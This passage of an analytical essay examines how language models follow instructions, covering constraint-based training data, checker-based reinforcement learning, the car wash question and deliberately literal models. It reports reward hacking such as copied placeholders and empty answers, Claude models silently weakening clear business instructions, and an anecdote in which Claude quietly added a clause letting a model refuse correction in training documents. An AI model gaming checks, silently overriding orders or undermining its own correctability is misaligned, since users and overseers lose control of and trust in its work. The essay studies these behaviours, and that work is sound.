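In constraint back-translation, the answer comes before the constraints. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) starts with an existing request and answer, then adds constraints to the request that the answer already meets. A program can produce some of these by counting the words in the answer or the sentences in each paragraph, and a language model can produce others by describing the situation the answer assumes.

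Nobody wanted the limit in this case either. If an email happens to have 33 words, developers might add a 40-word limit to the request. Still, this method helps to avoid the near-empty answers that Yoon and colleagues described. Suppose 100 people write to the landlord, and 20 of the emails have at most 40 words. If developers add a 40-word limit to the requests for those 20, a perfect imitator that sees the limit will write emails like those 20. All of them were attempts to get the deposit back, so the useless sentence about the deposit isn't among them.

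Ordinary answers seldom meet strange constraints. For example, a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will almost never appear by accident, so the method can't give a model practice at writing one.

The tuned Mistral models reportedly followed complex instructions better and had a higher average on general benchmarks than the original model. But many of those benchmarks test commonsense reasoning, so the higher average is weak evidence about whether the answers became more useful.

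### What the model gains by imitating this data

Lambert and colleagues removed the persona data from supervised tuning and left the other datasets in place. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, and its average over all twelve evaluations fell from 60.1 to 58.6. Its win rate rose from 12.4% to 13.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to general requests with a reference model's.

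The persona data also included maths and coding demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the demonstrations with constraints. The maths and coding data probably don't explain the IFEval result, though, since the score fell only to 70.6% in a separate run without the maths data. The demonstrations with constraints are therefore the most likely source of most of the 19-point gain.

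The persona data seems to reduce general answer quality only slightly, if at all. The difference of 1.1 points could easily come from chance, and Lambert and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs for this test. Removing the WildChat conversations, which contain real people's questions, had a larger effect, lowering the win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%.

Constraints and a checker don't guarantee a gain either. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 64 answers to each of their synthetic prompts, then tuned the same model on answers that passed. Its IFEval score fell from 72.6% to 72.1%. Only 40% of the prompts provided anything to learn from. A model that is already instruction-tuned may also have little to gain from imitating its own successful answers. In Tülu 3, by contrast, a pretrained model imitated the stronger GPT-4o.

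Selecting answers with a checker can also distort what the model imitates. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints, and each model met all of them in only 6% to 26% of its answers. Over half of the fully correct answers were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five, so a dataset of passing answers would contain mostly easy prompts.

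It could also collect empty answers. Suppose 5% of a teacher model's answers are empty ones that always pass, and its real answers pass 20% of the time. The share of empty answers among the survivors is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 21%

and a student would learn to write them at that rate. AutoIF's extra score for fit guards against this.

### When the checker gives the reward

The strongest evidence that constraints can crowd out the task comes from reinforcement learning, not from imitation. Pyatkin and colleagues took the Tülu 3 model that had been through supervised tuning and preference training, and rewarded it for meeting constraints. The table sets their results beside the supervised comparison from Lambert and colleagues:

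| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without persona data | 53.6% | 13.5% |
| Supervised, with persona data | 72.8% | 12.4% |
| After preference training | 81.1% | 33.5% |
| Then rewarded for constraints alone | 92.2% | 21.3% |
| Then rewarded for constraints and preferred answers | 86.1% | 31.6% |

Reinforcement learning on constraints alone raised the model's IFEval score by 11 points but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 12 points, a drop of more than a third. Its scores for maths, knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points or less, so the model had mostly kept its abilities.

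Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without considering the constraints, and it rated the answers the model gave before this training higher. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is more troubling, because those requests had no random constraints attached and the model still answered them less well.

Some of the loss was avoidable. In the last row of the table, a reward model trained on preferences also scored each answer that met at least one constraint. An answer above a threshold gained 1 point, and an answer at or below it lost half a point. Suppose each of the three constraints in the tenant's prompt is worth 1 point. For constraints alone, the useless sentence about the deposit earns 3 and the real email, which has a forbidden comma, earns 2. With the adjustment, the sentence falls to 2.5 and the email rises to 3, so training favours the email. An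 email without the comma would earn 4.

The adjustment recovered about five sixths of the lost win rate but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval. On IFBench, the model scored 30%, compared with 44.6% when rewarded for constraints alone and 25.5% before either kind of training.

Yoon and colleagues measured answer quality on prompts where a model had failed the constraints before reinforcement learning and passed them afterwards. Quality dropped by an average of 2.05 points on a ten-point scale, so on many of these prompts the model had given up a good part of the answer to pass. With their bonus for answers of normal likelihood, the average drop was 0.28 points.

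Lambert and colleagues had seen the problem earlier, when a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model led to outputs with no meaningful content. A stronger penalty helped, but not always. In one of the paper's examples that were supposed to be free of the problem, the prompt asked for the length of a pen in five paragraphs, and the model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five.

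### Checking for intent and setting traps

Guo and colleagues tried to prevent such answers with IFDecorator, a method that also uses reinforcement learning. Their example is a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets, with the format shown as "<<title>>". A model can pass the check by copying "<<title>>" without inventing a title.

Their method generates prompts that the model can sometimes but not always solve, then adds a check on intent. A judge model works out what the instruction is really asking for and decides whether the answer provides it. The model gets a reward only if the answer passes this check and every constraint:

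reward = 1 if the answer serves the intent and meets all the constraints, and 0 otherwise

To test whether this worked, the team wrote trap prompts that invite shortcuts and did not use them in the reward. A program checks the responses for four kinds of evasion: copied placeholders, lists with dummy entries, repetition to reach a required count, and section markers with nothing under them. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts for which the model's response contains at least one of these.

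The check on intent lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came only from checking programs, the rate rose as high as 65.74%. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7% and left its average on twelve general benchmarks almost unchanged (67.0 before, 67.2 after). A version trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, but that higher score was misleading because its hack rate was high.

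The traps catch only the evasions that Guo and colleagues thought of, so 7.60% isn't the rate of all evasive answers. The judge's ability also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, IFEval still rose to 81.9%, but the general average fell by more than two points. Like OpenAI's labelers, the judge has only the text, so it can infer that somebody who asks for a title wants one, but not why they want angle brackets.

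Other recent results suggest that a model can learn to follow constraints without being rewarded specifically for following them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) included checked demonstrations with constraints in supervised tuning, then compared ways of continuing training from the same model. Preference training with a judge that scored how well answers served the request did as well as reinforcement learning with a checker on IFEval, and came within two points of it on Multi-IF, another test of instruction following.

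Changing the constraints may also help. *LIFT* reports that training on the constraints Pyatkin and colleagues released barely improved models' scores on drafting documents and often led to reward hacking, while training on its own set of 34,258 drafting tasks was more robust. In that set, constraints apply to particular sections, and a judge also scores the content a section must contain.

### Why arbitrary limits belong in the data

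Despite these problems, there is a good case for training on constraints given without a reason. People often set such constraints and want them followed. About a quarter of InstructGPT's training requests included them. More recently, *SEQUOR* (2026) used a language model to find constraints in a large collection of real conversations with assistants. Removing duplicates and constraints that can't apply to different tasks left 1,446, including one that all responses must be snarky.

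Someone who asks for at most 50 words may be filling in a form, following a teacher's rules or tired of long answers, and shouldn't have to explain which. A model that followed limits only when their purpose was clear would be overreaching, and it would be useless to a programmer whose software rejects any answer in the wrong format. Random constraints could be good training because they teach a model to follow a limit even when the reason is unclear.

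The argument is weaker for some constraints than for others. One of the Tülu 3 team's prompts asks for the length of a pen and requires the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly". The model replied that a pen might be timberlike because it resembles wooden materials, then discussed what "unconnectedly" seems to imply. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting this. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that constraints chosen because a program can check them may seem unnatural or contrived. To stay closer to real use, they collected some of their constraints from people who use language models.

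Models can also learn only so much from easy constraints. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises Tülu 3 for using only constraints that a program can check and that all apply at once. People often set conditional constraints instead, such as keeping an email short unless the landlord has asked for details. The paper promotes a rival method, so its claim that Tülu 3 generalises poorly should be treated with some caution, but it is consistent with the low IFBench scores.

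### Where a constraint applies and why

Recent datasets label constraints in more detail than earlier ones did. *ScopeIF* (2026) has 17,968 instructions with an average of 4.83 constraints each, and labels the part of the answer that each constraint governs. *LIFT* similarly ties constraints to sections of a document. These labels help a model apply a word limit to a report's summary and not to the whole report, but they don't include the reason for the limit.

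*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, comes somewhat closer because it places each rule only in text whose author could plausibly have written it, though the author still gives no reason for the rule. For instance, a rule about naming branches can appear in a project file or a system prompt but not in a tool description.

None of these datasets gives a reason for each constraint. Including one would allow useful demonstrations of how the reason affects the answer. Suppose the tenant wants at most 50 words because an online form cuts off the rest. A 52-word email would lose its ending, so the writer has to count carefully. If the tenant wants at most 50 words because Mr Hale ignores long emails, two extra words do no harm, and a writer might reasonably use them to give the date the money is due. The limit is the same in both requests, so a model that imitated both answers would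 have to use the reason to decide how strictly to apply it.

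## The car wash question

Giving the reason for a request doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk, which would have left the car at home.

A model that says "walk" has neglected part of the wording, because the user stated his purpose as well as asking how to cover 50 metres. The answer looks like literal compliance because walking is a sensible way to cover that distance. The user left out only that the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. Anyone who asks the question takes this for granted rather than hinting at it, so it isn't an implicature.

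In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five said "drive" every time and 33 never did. Those that said "walk" cited the short distance, saving fuel and the environment. One could also defend "walk" by supposing that the car is already there, since people who have to bring it don't normally ask whether to walk, but the models mostly gave other reasons. Of 10,000 people given the same two choices, 71.5% chose driving, so many people get it wrong too.

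### How distance outweighs the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open models leaned towards each answer. They put the car wash 100 metres away, worded the question in six ways and added "Final:" after each prompt. They then read off the probability of each answer coming next and calculated

score = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as likely. The models wrote no text before answering, so they had no chance to reason first.

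Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8 (the highest means odds of about a million to one). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six. The researchers also asked about filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. Across the three errands, the six failing models got 9 of 108 prompts right. The tyre question is debatable, however, since the paper's list of unstated requirements includes not driving on a flat tyre.

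To find out which words mattered, Li and colleagues replaced either the goal or the distance with a blank, a vaguer phrase or a phrase with the opposite implication. Every change to the distance moved every model towards driving. Changes to the goal usually had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. But the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement, so they rely more on an experiment in which they varied the distance.

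They used 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. If the goal settled the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, with no pull from the distance itself. Instead, the scores for both errands fell in much the same way as the distance grew:

car wash score at distance d ≈ coffee score at distance d + a fixed shift

| Model | Coffee score, 10 m | Car wash score, 10 m | Average shift | Car wash answer becomes "drive" at |
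|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The goal of washing the car counts against walking, but a short distance outweighs it. The goal's effect is only roughly constant across distances. For Qwen3-8B, it lowers the score by 8.8 at 10 metres, nearly twice the average.

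GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash question right mainly because it barely favours walking even when the trip is for coffee. But in Wunderlich's test, which required models to give their reasoning along with a choice, it chose "drive" in only one of ten attempts.

### Right answers that don't depend on the goal

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test without considering the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement, for example by changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They measured

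selectivity = how often the model takes the more demanding option when the requirement applies − how often it does so when the requirement is gone

The model that always drives would score 1 − 1 = 0. In July 2026, the team put the questions to ten models seven times each. When nothing required the demanding option, the models still chose it 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement but acted on an absent one 18% of the time, which gives it a selectivity of 0.82. This is mild overreach, since the model serves a need the person doesn't have.

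Models missed requirements most often in the 16 pairs where, as with the car wash, something had to be at the destination. When the requirement applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

### Which prompts restore the right answer

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for the part of a system prompt that would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 say "drive". Each version of the prompt had 20 trials:

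| System prompt | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, user profile and further background | 20 of 20 |

The model usually answered "walk" even though the profile included the fact it needed, that the car was parked in the user's driveway. STAR, a format from job interviews, adds no facts about the car. It makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result in order, so the model has to name the task before recommending anything. The task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. Jo's explanation is that a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so a goal it has already written affects the recommendation.

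In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the short STAR prompt. The model answered correctly in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. When Jo put the same STAR steps inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model said "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model's response began with "Short answer: Walk" but recommended driving after the STAR steps showed that the car had to be at the car wash.

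The order of answer and reasoning may not be the only cause in that example. The long prompt also had the model play a job candidate and asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. With the profile that produced no correct answers, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't just reaching the right conclusion too late. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's hard to say how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

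Neither study included an errand for which walking was right, so a prompt that produced more correct "drive" answers may just have made models answer "drive" more often, whatever the errand. Li and colleagues did include such errands, and tested three similar prompts on four models. One prompt asked the model to list the conditions its goal depends on. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04.

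### Salience bias

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as an example of salience bias, in which prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to calculate and overlook a condition the task depends on. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Prices, times and distances make each one look like an ordinary planning problem.

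Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but it identified the problem and declined to plan around it in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5% of cases, and the weakest model in 8.8%. Models did so less often when a request contained more numbers.

These rates exaggerate the problem in ordinary use because, when building the benchmark, the researchers kept requests that had fooled strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Every request is also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, as it would on BullshitBench. The car wash errand, however, is possible if the person drives.

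Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem and complied anyway, then asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But the models had already shown in these cases that they knew something was wrong, so the result is weak evidence about cases in which a model noticed nothing.

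### Later answers

Models continued to disagree after the question became famous. Opper, Wunderlich's company, later polled 50 models in *I want to wash my car*, and 36 of the 49 votes were for walking. Claude Opus 4.8 chose driving when Opper polled it alone, and explained that the car had to be at the car wash, but a single answer can't show how reliable the model is. *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, published in September 2026, reports that leading models still frequently answer "walk".

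A correct answer to this exact question is also weaker evidence than it was in February. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models have since learned the answer from the internet. Li and colleagues' other errands are a better test for new models until those spread online too.

### What could cause the mistake

In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks attributes the mistake to a statistical association in training text, which often links short distances with walking. The distance experiment fits this explanation well, since the preference for walking fades smoothly as the distance grows. But all seven models were finished chat models, so the scores could have followed the same curve if the demonstrations used to tune them had recommended walking for short trips.

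The LessWrong post *the base model lens* argues that many silly errors are habits from pretraining that later training fails to suppress. Its main example is a well-known riddle about a surgeon, altered so that the usual answer is wrong. Models give the usual answer anyway. The car wash mistake may have the same origin, but the post offers only a plausible interpretation, without an experiment that compares training stages.

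Models may also fail because they reason too little. Chris Hay, also of IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off. In Wunderlich's test, Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it.

Reasoning helped Qwen3-8B much less. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, ran this model 210 times with five system prompts. In the sampled runs, it recommended walking 85% to 100% of the time with every prompt, whether thinking was on or off. With the prompt that contained only the adviser role and STAR, it always recommended walking. Thinking had seemed to help in an earlier run, but a length limit had cut off 31 of the reasoning texts before the model could answer.

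Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to look for the answer before Qwen3-8B wrote it. Just before the answer, the second model output "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. It also output "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The samples are tiny, but they suggest that Qwen3-8B defaults to walking and that reasoning occasionally overrides this. Too little reasoning could then explain why a model doesn't correct the mistake, but not why it leans towards walking.

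To separate a habit learned from demonstrations from an association learned in pretraining, researchers would have to compare a pretrained model with its supervised version. Li and colleagues' score would suit this, because a model doesn't need to hold a conversation to get one. The comparison should include the coffee errand too, as an example with invented scores shows:

| Version | Coffee | Car wash | Shift due to the goal |
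|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Tuned on dataset A | +6 | +1 | −5 |
| Tuned on dataset B | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Both tuned models now recommend walking to the car wash, with the same score. Dataset A taught a general preference for walking and left the goal's influence unchanged. Dataset B reduced that influence, which is much closer to teaching literal compliance. If the pretrained model already had a score of +1 for the car wash, neither dataset would be needed to explain the mistake.

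None of these car wash studies made that comparison, though suitable models are available. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares 14 pairs of pretrained and finished models, including some from the Qwen3.5 family, with thinking switched off to keep the comparison fair. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studies invented references using versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 from before and after supervised tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 date from 2024, so they can't have learned the answer from the viral posts.

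## GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8: literal reading as a design choice

Some literal behaviour is deliberate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models that follow the wording of a prompt more closely than their predecessors did, and both told developers to expect the change.

### What the developers wrote

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the company trained this 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally than its predecessors", which had inferred people's intent more freely. OpenAI therefore advised developers to review their old prompts, and said that one firm, clear sentence would almost always correct unexpected behavior.

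OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-4.1 gains a lot from instructions most programmers wouldn't need, such as being told to finish the job. The company added three reminders to the prompt of an agent that fixes software bugs: keep going until the problem is solved, look in the files instead of guessing, and plan before each step. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs, rose by close to 20%. Planning out loud can help any model without a built-in reasoning step, but in OpenAI's experiments it raised the pass rate by only 4%, so the other two reminders probably account for most of the gain.

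Anthropic moved in the same direction with the Claude 4 models of 2025, which it trained to follow instructions more precisely. It warned customers who liked the way earlier models went "above and beyond" that they might now have to ask for it. Claude Opus 4.7 went further in April 2026. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes Anthropic's migration guide, which told developers that the model takes instructions literally and "will not silently generalize". According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the next version likewise doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that the user didn't make. If a user corrects the formatting of a report's first section, the model won't apply the correction to the other nine. Anthropic recommends writing "every section, not just the first one".

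According to gu-log, in the week Opus 4.7 came out, Reddit users asked whether it was a regression, and Opus 4.6 ranked above it for instruction following on LM Arena, where people vote on answers. Voters may have preferred the model that guessed what they meant, and they may also have been using prompts that suited Opus 4.6. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding product Claude Code, said he needed a few days to learn to work with Opus 4.7 effectively.

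### Why a developer might want this

Anthropic says it likes literal reading because it is precise and reduces "thrash". It says Opus 4.8 generally does better with carefully tuned prompts, when extracting data into a fixed structure, and in pipelines where developers want predictable behaviour.

Suppose a company runs 50,000 invoices a night through a prompt that copies each invoice's date into a database. One invoice is dated 31 June. A model that corrects apparent mistakes might change this to 30 June or 1 July, and the database would accept either. A literal model copies "31 June", the database rejects the record, and a clerk looks at the invoice. The literal answer works better for the company here because its checks were designed for a model that only copies.

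Small departures also add up. If a model makes a sensible change to its instructions in 2% of steps, a ten-step pipeline runs as written only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. A literal misreading at least tends to recur in the same place, so the developer can find it and add the missing sentence.

All this assumes a developer who will run the same prompt thousands of times and can spend time perfecting it, whereas someone typing a request once has no chance to refine it.

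### Bugs that the model finds and leaves out

Anthropic's best example of literalness going wrong is code review. Developers often tell a model reviewing code to "only report high-severity issues" or not to nitpick. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026) describes the risk that Opus 4.7 would report fewer bugs under such a prompt, and Anthropic gives the same warning for Opus 4.8. The model may investigate as thoroughly as an older one and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below the stated threshold.

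Some invented numbers show how this can make a better model look worse. Suppose the code contains 20 real bugs, five of them severe, and both models have instructions to report only severe ones:

| | Older model | Literal model |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 10 | 15 |
| Severe bugs reported | 4 | 5 |
| Minor bugs reported anyway | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms reported | 4 | 1 |
| Precision (real bugs among those reported) | 8/12 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |
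| Recall (share of all real bugs reported) | 8/20 = 40% | 5/20 = 25% |

A developer who tracks recall sees it fall from 40% to 25% and may go back to the older model, even though the new model found more bugs and reported every severe one, exactly as instructed. Anthropic therefore attributes the fall to the developer's setup, not a loss of ability, though it gives no figures for its size.

Whether the model has failed the developer depends on why the developer wrote the instruction. A developer who wanted only severe bugs now gets them. But the developer may have written the prompt for an earlier model that reported trivial issues regardless of instructions, and exaggerated to get a tolerable list. "Only report high-severity issues" then meant something like "leave out comments about style". That wording worked when the model only partly followed it, but it no longer expresses what the developer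 wants once a model follows it fully.

The model can also misjudge severity. If it rates one of the five severe bugs as minor, it leaves that bug out of the report, and nobody knows it found the bug. Anthropic therefore suggests asking for every issue, along with its estimated severity and the model's confidence, and filtering the list in a separate step. A developer who wants a single pass should replace "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

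### Giving reasons and stating assumptions

Users can get more out of a model that follows instructions literally by stating their purpose in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* says the model reads prompts "in a literal and thorough manner", but tells developers to cut their step-by-step instructions. It advises them to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it, because detailed steps left over from older prompts can produce mechanical answers. It reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions.

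Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has similar advice under the heading "Give the reason, not only the request". Its template has the user explain the larger task, who it is for and what the result will allow them to do before making the request. Anthropic's general guide illustrates the benefit with a rule against ellipses. If the developer adds that a speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, the model has reason to avoid other unpronounceable symbols too. Anthropic publishes no measurements with this advice, and the car wash question shows that a model can be given the goal and still not use it.

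The same guides warn of overreach. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email that nobody requested or makes backup copies of code as a precaution. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning about code review, but adds that Opus 5 can expand a task or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. Anthropic suggests instructing Opus 5 to mention in a sentence that a request seems mistaken, then carry it out as asked "rather than quietly narrowing, widening, or transforming it". Developers using Opus 5 may therefore have to guard against both overly literal reading and overreach.

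Literalness varies from one model to the next without a steady trend. Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came just before the literal Opus 4.7, tended to create extra files and add unrequested flexibility. In October 2026, Anthropic's general guide still listed literal instruction following among the ways Sonnet 5 differed from Sonnet 4.6. For Sonnet 5.5 it listed "initiative and scope" instead, and for Opus 5.5 it listed neither.

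According to OpenAI's newest advice, in *Using GPT-6.2*, the top model in that family, Astra, can be too hesitant. When the user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. OpenAI suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. It should stop to ask only if the task's scope changes significantly, it is blocked, a decision belongs to the user, or the next action is destructive or irreversible.

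Stating an assumption changes the arithmetic of guessing and asking. On Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scale, where a right answer scores 1, suppose that a user who sees a wrong assumption can correct it at a cost c and then gets the right answer. If the guess is right with probability p,

expected score from a stated guess = p + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p)c

while asking still scores 1 − λ, with λ the penalty for a question. In the Annie example, an unstated guess scored 0.2 and asking scored 0.9. A stated guess would score 0.92 there if a correction costs twice as much as a question (c = 0.2). The advantage disappears if correcting the work is expensive, which is presumably why OpenAI limits the advice to reversible assumptions.

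### Silent changes to clear orders

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models change clear instructions. The study gave 15 models the same 145 prompts, for 2,175 runs in all. The prompts were lawful requests from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal API. A model passed if it wrote what the user ordered or kept any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. It committed a silent override if it weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

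For example, a manager might ask a model for a policy that gives staff five days to appeal against a warning, and the model might write "at least five working days, or longer where circumstances require". The sentence reads well, so the manager may not notice the difference until someone appeals on the ninth day.

Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode instructions on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models together did so 5.8% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came closest to the Claude models with 13.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with 12.4%. Without those two, the average for the remaining eleven is about 4.5%. The gap was widest in four areas:

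| Area | The two Claude models | The other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Personnel | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All 12 areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

The headline rates for the Claude models may be slightly low because their denominators include prompts without a complete result. Among complete cases, the rates were 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2. With one run per prompt, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 is about eight percentage points either way. The figures for single areas are rough because each area had only around a dozen prompts. Neither problem could explain a gap this large.

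### What counts as an override

The definition of an override matters more than the sample size. A lawyer asked to write a contract clause might routinely add "to the extent permitted by law", which one judge would count as weakening the instruction and another would consider competent drafting. The other 13 models had an override rate of 19.9% on legal prompts, more than three times their overall rate, so either these prompts lead most models to make changes or ordinary legal caution is being counted as an override.

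A strict judge would raise every model's rate, though, so strictness alone can't explain the difference between Claude and the rest. Length might explain a little of it. Anthropic says that Opus 5 often writes longer documents than earlier models, and if Opus 5.5 does the same, its drafts have more room for unrequested clauses.

Waseem AlShikh also has a stake in the result. Writer lists him as its co-founder and chief technology officer. The company sells businesses a platform for AI agents that runs on its own Palmyra models but also supports other companies' models, according to AI Engineer's *When Vectors Break Down* (2025). Writer competes with Anthropic for customers who send requests like the ones in the study. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want a replication by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

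Claude's statements about itself are the weakest evidence in the study. AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides in four-turn conversations. Claude explicitly admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of them, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%. But asking why the model ignored an instruction presupposes that it did, and models often accept what a question presupposes. A useful control would be to make the same accusation about drafts that followed the instruction exactly, and measure how often Claude still admitted to an override.

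Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. The essay responds to users who accused Claude in November 2026 of secretly sabotaging their projects, especially machine learning projects. Such suspicions have some history. Anthropic had announced hidden safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective at certain AI research, partly by modifying the user's prompt, but withdrew the plan after criticism. Anthropic also says it held back some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. But as the essay's title suggests, an overeager model can look like a saboteur even if no one intended sabotage.

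In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Opus 5.5 to prepare training documents that would make a model's willingness to accept correction seem natural "even in extreme cases". Claude silently added an exception that let a model decline a change it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it saw, although the same technique had worked for other unlikely beliefs. When questioned, Claude conceded that Lundqvist hadn't requested the exception and that its notes recorded no reason for it, then offered a likely one. Lundqvist calls the evidence highly anecdotal, and Claude's explanation is a guess about its own past behaviour.

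### Exact execution and filled gaps

Developers who want exact execution and users who want their gaps filled are mostly talking about different parts of a request, so their demands conflict less than they seem to. Opus 4.8, reading literally, leaves a gap unfilled when the user has said nothing about the other nine sections, whereas the overrides in AlShikh's study changed things the user had said. A model that filled gaps sensibly and followed explicit instructions as written would probably satisfy most people on either side.

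Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants when it meets something the prompt didn't anticipate, and that this happens more often as jobs get longer. If building a program takes 200 small decisions and the user has specified 50 of them, reading the prompt literally gives no answer for the other 150. A model that stopped at each one would be of little use. The invoice pipeline has hardly any such decisions, so its developer loses little by forbidding guesses.

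Overriding a clear order is harder to justify. The best argument for it is that a lawful order can still be bad, and the areas with the highest rates are those in which a document can hurt people who had no part in ordering it, such as employees and patients. But that is a reason to object or to decline part of the work. If the model softens a policy without mentioning it, the user can't overrule the change or learn from it.

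Some cases fall in between. Suppose a shop owner asks the model for a policy of refunds within 30 days and doesn't mention faulty goods, for which the law may require more. Adding a clause about faulty goods fills a gap if the owner forgot them, but changes the request if the owner wanted only the 30-day rule. The model can write that rule and put a sentence about faulty goods below it, which would pass AlShikh's test and take the owner a few seconds.

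### Where the behaviour comes from

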